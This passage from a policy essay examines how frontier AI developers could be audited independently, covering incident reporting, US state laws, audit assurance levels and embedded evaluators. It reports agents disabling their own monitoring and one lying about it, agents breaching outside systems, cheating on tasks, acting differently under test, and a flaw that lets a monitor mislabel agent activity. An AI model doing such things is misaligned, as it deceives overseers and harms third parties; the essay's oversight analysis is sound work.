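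The study's categories apply fairly easily to the evaluators inside OpenAI, though it did not cover them. METR has considerable design authority, because it chooses what to look for within the run it examines. It has little infrastructure authority, because OpenAI owns the model and decides whether there will be another visit. A donor could pay for all of METR's staff and computers without changing this.

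Government testers are in a stronger position in some ways. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have public funding, so a developer cannot dismiss their researchers or cut their budgets. They depend on politicians instead, and both governments dropped the word "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. Developers gave both institutes access to models voluntarily at first. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test major new models before and after release. A tester with no legal right to a model has to consider whether a harsh report will make the developer less willing to share the next one.

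### Reporting their own incidents

An outside body can investigate an incident only after hearing about it, and the developer often hears first. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI disclosed more than a general rule of secrecy would have allowed, but readers learned about many of the cases months after they happened.

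The delay mattered most in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". He had good reason to object even if little harm resulted, because for about three months the officials responsible for the portal could not check for damage or warn anyone.

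On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company concerned only with its image would probably not have admitted that it lacked an explanation.

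Anthropic provides the best evidence that a developer can judge itself harshly. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

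This is evidence that companies don't always define problems in ways that clear their own products. The conclusion was embarrassing for Anthropic and makes its models look less safe to customers. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for candour, but that reputation is useful to the public only if the company sometimes publishes things it would rather not, as it did here.

A company's admissions against its own interest deserve more trust than its reassurances. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, but readers still depend on the company's choice of evidence and its reading of the records for that finding. British government testers had reported a separate incident that was not among the four. A body with its own staff and tests can therefore add cases that a company's account leaves out, even when the company is frank about the rest.

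### Testing without permission

Some testers avoid negotiating access by using products that anyone can buy. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its own safety tests, including how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8 per cent.

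A comparison like this avoids some of the dependence. The developer doesn't have to approve the testers or the questions, and it has no right to redact the results. It also can't cite a fall in its own figure and leave out its competitors, as the chemical industry can with Responsible Care. The comparison also shows a gap between Google's two models that a customer would have missed by judging them on the company's general reputation or its safety framework.

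Testers still need working accounts, though, and developers write the terms of use. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Testing a released product also produces evidence only after the developer has decided to release it. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. An evaluator inside the company can look for this in a model's unedited reasoning and in records of its everyday use, neither of which an ordinary customer can see.

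Gray Swan also has a tie to OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks. One of Gray Swan's founders, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee the same year. OpenAI's model came first on the cheating test. Readers should know about this connection, but it isn't evidence that the result is wrong, and the model may well have earned first place. Readers could rely more on the ranking if a group with no such tie repeated the tests and got the same order.

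Even a tracker with no ties to any developer would miss some of the danger. It could not have found the Hugging Face intrusion, which began inside OpenAI's test environment.

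## Which countermeasures would carry over to AI developers?

The countermeasures that changed behaviour in other fields were ones that someone could enforce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order a reactor to shut down, and medical journals could refuse to publish a trial. An AI developer that ignores an outside evaluator mostly risks bad publicity. Whether a measure would carry over therefore depends largely on who could enforce it.

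### What the rules say now

Three US states have passed laws on the most capable AI models: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and, in July 2026, Illinois (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares them. All three cover models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, although New York also sets a minimum computing cost of $100 million. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table lists these laws alongside the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed in November 2026.

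| | Outside checks | Reports of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No compulsory audit | Within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audit every year, from January 2028 | Within 72 hours; within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it must have independent evaluators test their models | Required under the EU's AI Act |
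| Paris Call | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information; no deadline |

No state required an outside audit as of December 2026, and Illinois's requirement does not begin until 2028. The EU code's rule on testing is firmer, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), but it applies only to signatories. They also note that California requires developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including models the public may never see.

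The Paris Call, published in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, France, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The wording on outside testing supports this criticism. It includes a general promise of "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but lets developers support this as appropriate and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already invites evaluators on its own terms could therefore continue as before. Developers make a more definite promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

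The state laws may also miss some important models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer with one larger model would still have to publish a safety framework. But Illinois requires a published report before release for frontier models, so a very capable model below the 10²⁶ threshold could apparently be released without one.

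### The power behind each measure

A regulator that doesn't promote the industry is fairly easy to set up. In Illinois the attorney general enforces the law, and the state's emergency management agency also receives the reports. The NRC's power to stop a plant is harder to copy. Illinois can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

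Frontier developers don't depend on grants that an agency could refuse, but they do want customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments should require audits of the AI systems they buy and require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. The nuclear industry's insurer put pressure on plants in a similar way. These requirements would work less well if the buyer were a defence ministry that badly wanted the best model available.

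The residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge had influence because the city could forbid a hazardous activity. A city in Illinois could not do the same with AI, because SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer could also train its models elsewhere. States or national governments are better placed to give the public a role, for instance by appointing lay members to a body that reads the full audit reports. Specialists would still run the tests, and the lay members would help decide how much risk is acceptable.

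Advance registration already has a partial equivalent. Large developers in Illinois will have to publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and explain any material change within 30 days. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy would probably have satisfied this rule, since the company published the new policy and its reasons. The rule would reveal a broken promise but not prevent it. To match a registered clinical trial, a developer would have to set the test, the threshold and the consequence before training a model, and keep to them for that model.

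In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something close to this. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, but the promises would be voluntary. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect the limit while its models became more dangerous.

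Peer inspection worked in nuclear power, where the NRC could act if a company ignored its peers. AI also has only a few leading companies, but they compete directly, and an engineer inspecting a rival would see its most valuable secrets. Outside evaluators are more realistic inspectors, though they too would need an authority that could act when a company ignored them.

Self-restraint is the hardest countermeasure to carry over to a whole company. The mirror-life researchers had little to give up, whereas a developer that stops alone may lose its business. Individual employees have more freedom to act. They can refuse a task or report it, provided the company cannot easily punish them.

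### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true. They argue that auditors should examine the whole company. An auditor who studies only the flagship product may overlook a riskier model that staff use internally. The product may also change after the audit if the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Even a company that protects its public product well may have poor security for its model weights.

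Their four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Independence rules | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and some internal information | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000–600,000 |
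| AAL-2 | Months or more; partial access to models' inner workings, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, income from varied sources, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Someone other than the developer pays; an oversight body can inspect the audit | Several million dollars a year |
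| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, visits at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several separate teams; government probably involved | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, although both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

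The strictest independence rules therefore apply to audits that nobody can yet carry out. But some of those rules don't need new technology. A government could now require someone other than the developer to pay for an AAL-1 audit. It could also adopt Brundage and colleagues' proposal that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

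They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accountants for American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. This might help avoid the problem with Responsible Care's audits, which checked management systems and not emissions. The Illinois audit could have the same weakness. It will check whether a developer complies with the law, which largely means publishing an adequate framework and following it, so a company that sets itself lenient thresholds might pass.

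Many of the paper's authors work at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess developers and could expect more work if audits became compulsory. They know better than most people what current evaluations miss, but somebody who wouldn't gain from that work should help decide how many audits are enough.

### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose *embedded assessments*, in which outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with much the same access as its own staff. They describe a trial at Anthropic in March 2026. In three weeks, one METR employee found several previously unknown weaknesses in the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. Changing one setting could make the system mislabel an agent's activity, which made it much less likely to detect what the agent did. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" without knowledge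 of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another bug within a day of METR finding it.

An evaluator who could only query a finished model would probably have missed both problems. But one trial at a company that agreed to it can't show what would happen at a reluctant company.

The main terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend or discuss are:

- *Access.* Evaluators see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. The developer grants further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must give to the evaluators.
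- *Cooling-off.* Evaluators wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Some senior US bank examiners already face a one-year ban on paid work for banks they supervised.
- *Legal protection.* The developer agrees not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The contract preserves whistleblowing rights and says what happens if a court demands the evaluators' records.
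- *Publication.* Evaluators report in detail at least every three months and keep editorial control. The developer can remove sensitive information, but not a finding it merely dislikes.
- *Escalation.* Serious concerns go to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body. Later versions should allow evaluators to go to the government if the company fails to act.

Existing arrangements fall short of this proposal. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact nearly any non-public information. Transluce's later agreement with OpenAI is also short and restricts what Transluce can publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of Anthropic's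 internal risk teams. The plan would come closer to the proposal if Anthropic carries it out, though Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

Charnock and colleagues favour keeping evaluators at the company continuously, because models and safeguards change quickly. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant. Evaluators who spend years in a company's office may come to sympathise with its staff, so Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them or having colleagues outside the company review their findings. They also mention an exit clause that would let a developer block publication. That might attract hesitant companies, but readers would then mostly see reports that companies were willing to publish.

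### Who pays, and who chooses

A common fund would remove one source of evaluators' dependence on the developers they evaluate. Every large developer would pay into it, and an independent body would choose the evaluators and pay them. Under Illinois law, each developer hires its own auditor, but the state can already charge large developers a share of the cost of running the scheme. It could extend that charge to cover audits.

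The body's power to choose evaluators would matter more than its money, because evaluators depend on developers mainly for access. Funding would not help an evaluator whom the developer could decline to invite back. Evaluators would need a legal right to enter, with no developer veto over who is chosen.

### Why checking a sample is not enough

When a developer says that a model is below a capability threshold, it is in effect declaring that the model poses no danger. An overseer could audit some of these declarations at random. The US policy on risky biology allows random audits of up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects fall outside its rules.

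Suppose an overseer audits a quarter of the declarations, and an audit always exposes a false one. A single false declaration then has a 25 per cent chance of discovery. If a developer makes *n* false declarations, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.75ⁿ

For five false declarations, this is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 per cent.

Sampling suits an agency that handles hundreds of proposals, because it shows how common false statements are and may catch people who make them repeatedly. But a frontier developer may release only a few major models a year. A mistake about one of them could be the one that matters, and the overseer would have a three in four chance of missing it.

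Sampling would not deter a dishonest company much either. If a false declaration carried Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, the average penalty would be a quarter of that, or $250,000. That is less than the lowest cost estimate for an AAL-1 audit.

A developer with few major models therefore needs someone to check every declaration. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, five AAL-1 audits would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million, at most 0.6 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. If an audit detects only 60 per cent of the false declarations it checks, a given false declaration has a 15 per cent chance of being caught when auditors check a quarter of all declarations, and a 60 per cent chance when they check every one. Neither approach finds a model that the company never mentions. To find one, auditors would have to account for the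 company's computing power, and Brundage and colleagues expect that accounting to be reliable only at the higher assurance levels.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

New York and Illinois give AI developers 72 hours to report an incident, far less than the three months that passed before Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. But the Illinois deadline runs only from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened, so a company that monitors its agents badly may learn of an incident late and still comply. The report also goes to Illinois officials, who may have no connection with the victim. The Paris Call, which Australia did not sign, supports warnings between companies and governments, but its signatories have not committed to building a new system for sharing them, only to exploring whether one would help.

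Employees can reveal incidents that a company has missed or hidden. The Illinois law bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations of it, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. This protects someone who reports that the company broke its own framework, but it may not protect someone who warns that the framework ignores a serious danger, since that might not be a violation. The Paris Call is broader, covering reasonable concerns about "systemic risks", but governments have only promised to offer such channels.

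Legal protection also has to work when the employer's motive is disputed. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 still disagree about the reason. A ban on retaliation is useful in a case like that only if a court or regulator can see the messages and policies involved. Charnock and colleagues want similar protection for evaluators, who might face retaliation from the developer or from their own employer.

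### The developers' objections

Developers' most obvious worry is secrecy. An on-site evaluator may overhear plans or see methods that a competitor would pay for, and attackers could learn a company's weaknesses from a leaked report. Charnock and colleagues reply that banks and nuclear plants already admit inspectors under tight controls. Evaluators could use company laptops, take no copies away and stay out of unrelated areas. With a cooling-off period, they might be less of a risk than employees, some of whom can go straight to a rival.

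The legal worry, that evaluators' notes could end up in a lawsuit, is harder to answer. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would be worthless. In a voluntary system, only companies that invite scrutiny would take the risk, so making assessments compulsory would at least spread it evenly.

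Developers can also say that assessments will slow them down. Vetting, supervision and interviews take up staff time. But evaluators can test a model while the company is still training it, so the tests need not delay its release. Accidents cause delays too. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face intrusion "temporarily slowed model development" and was very costly.

The shortage of experts is a more serious constraint. Few organisations can do this work, and long cooling-off periods may discourage people from joining them. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical, and rely mainly on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that groups with different skills could share an audit, and hope that demand will attract more people. Neither approach would quickly produce enough independent evaluators to work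 continuously at every leading company. Until there are more, it makes sense to send them first to the companies with the most capable models.

Developers' last objection is that foreign rivals would not face the same checks. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against an audit that costs a few million dollars and mostly runs alongside other work. It becomes strong again if the audit finds a danger that would take months to fix. A domestic law can't solve the problem of foreign rivals. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly so that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with shared standards, but nobody could do an AAL-4 audit when they wrote.

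### Where the nuclear and biological comparisons fail

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that outsiders can't easily detect its development, and that private companies do much of the work. Experts also disagree more about AI's risks than about nuclear risks. These differences matter more for some remedies than others. A resident inspector can be useful in an AI developer's office as well as in a power station, but AI evaluators often lack the settled engineering standards that NRC inspectors can use to judge a reactor.

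Controlling the ingredients might also carry over from nuclear weapons to AI. Some researchers want governments to track advanced chips the way nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, but Kaplan's figures raise doubts about how long that would work. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called the figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic's most capable models had probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, a limit on computing power would have to fall as training methods improve, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes much more slowly.

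Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when a policy doesn't transfer, because we can learn from why it doesn't. In 1946 the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Audit rules written mainly by American companies and their evaluators could meet the same suspicion in China. Another study found that countries needed considerable trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because sharing it could expose their own secrets.

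The biological comparison has different limits. A laboratory can destroy a dangerous virus before it leaves the building, but a developer earns money by giving millions of people access to its models, and it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Biosafety committees have some records of past laboratory infections from which to estimate the risk of an accident, while AI has no comparable record for the catastrophes that developers warn about. Some AI models, unlike viruses, also behave differently because someone is testing them, so a review that would be adequate for an experiment may not be adequate for a model.
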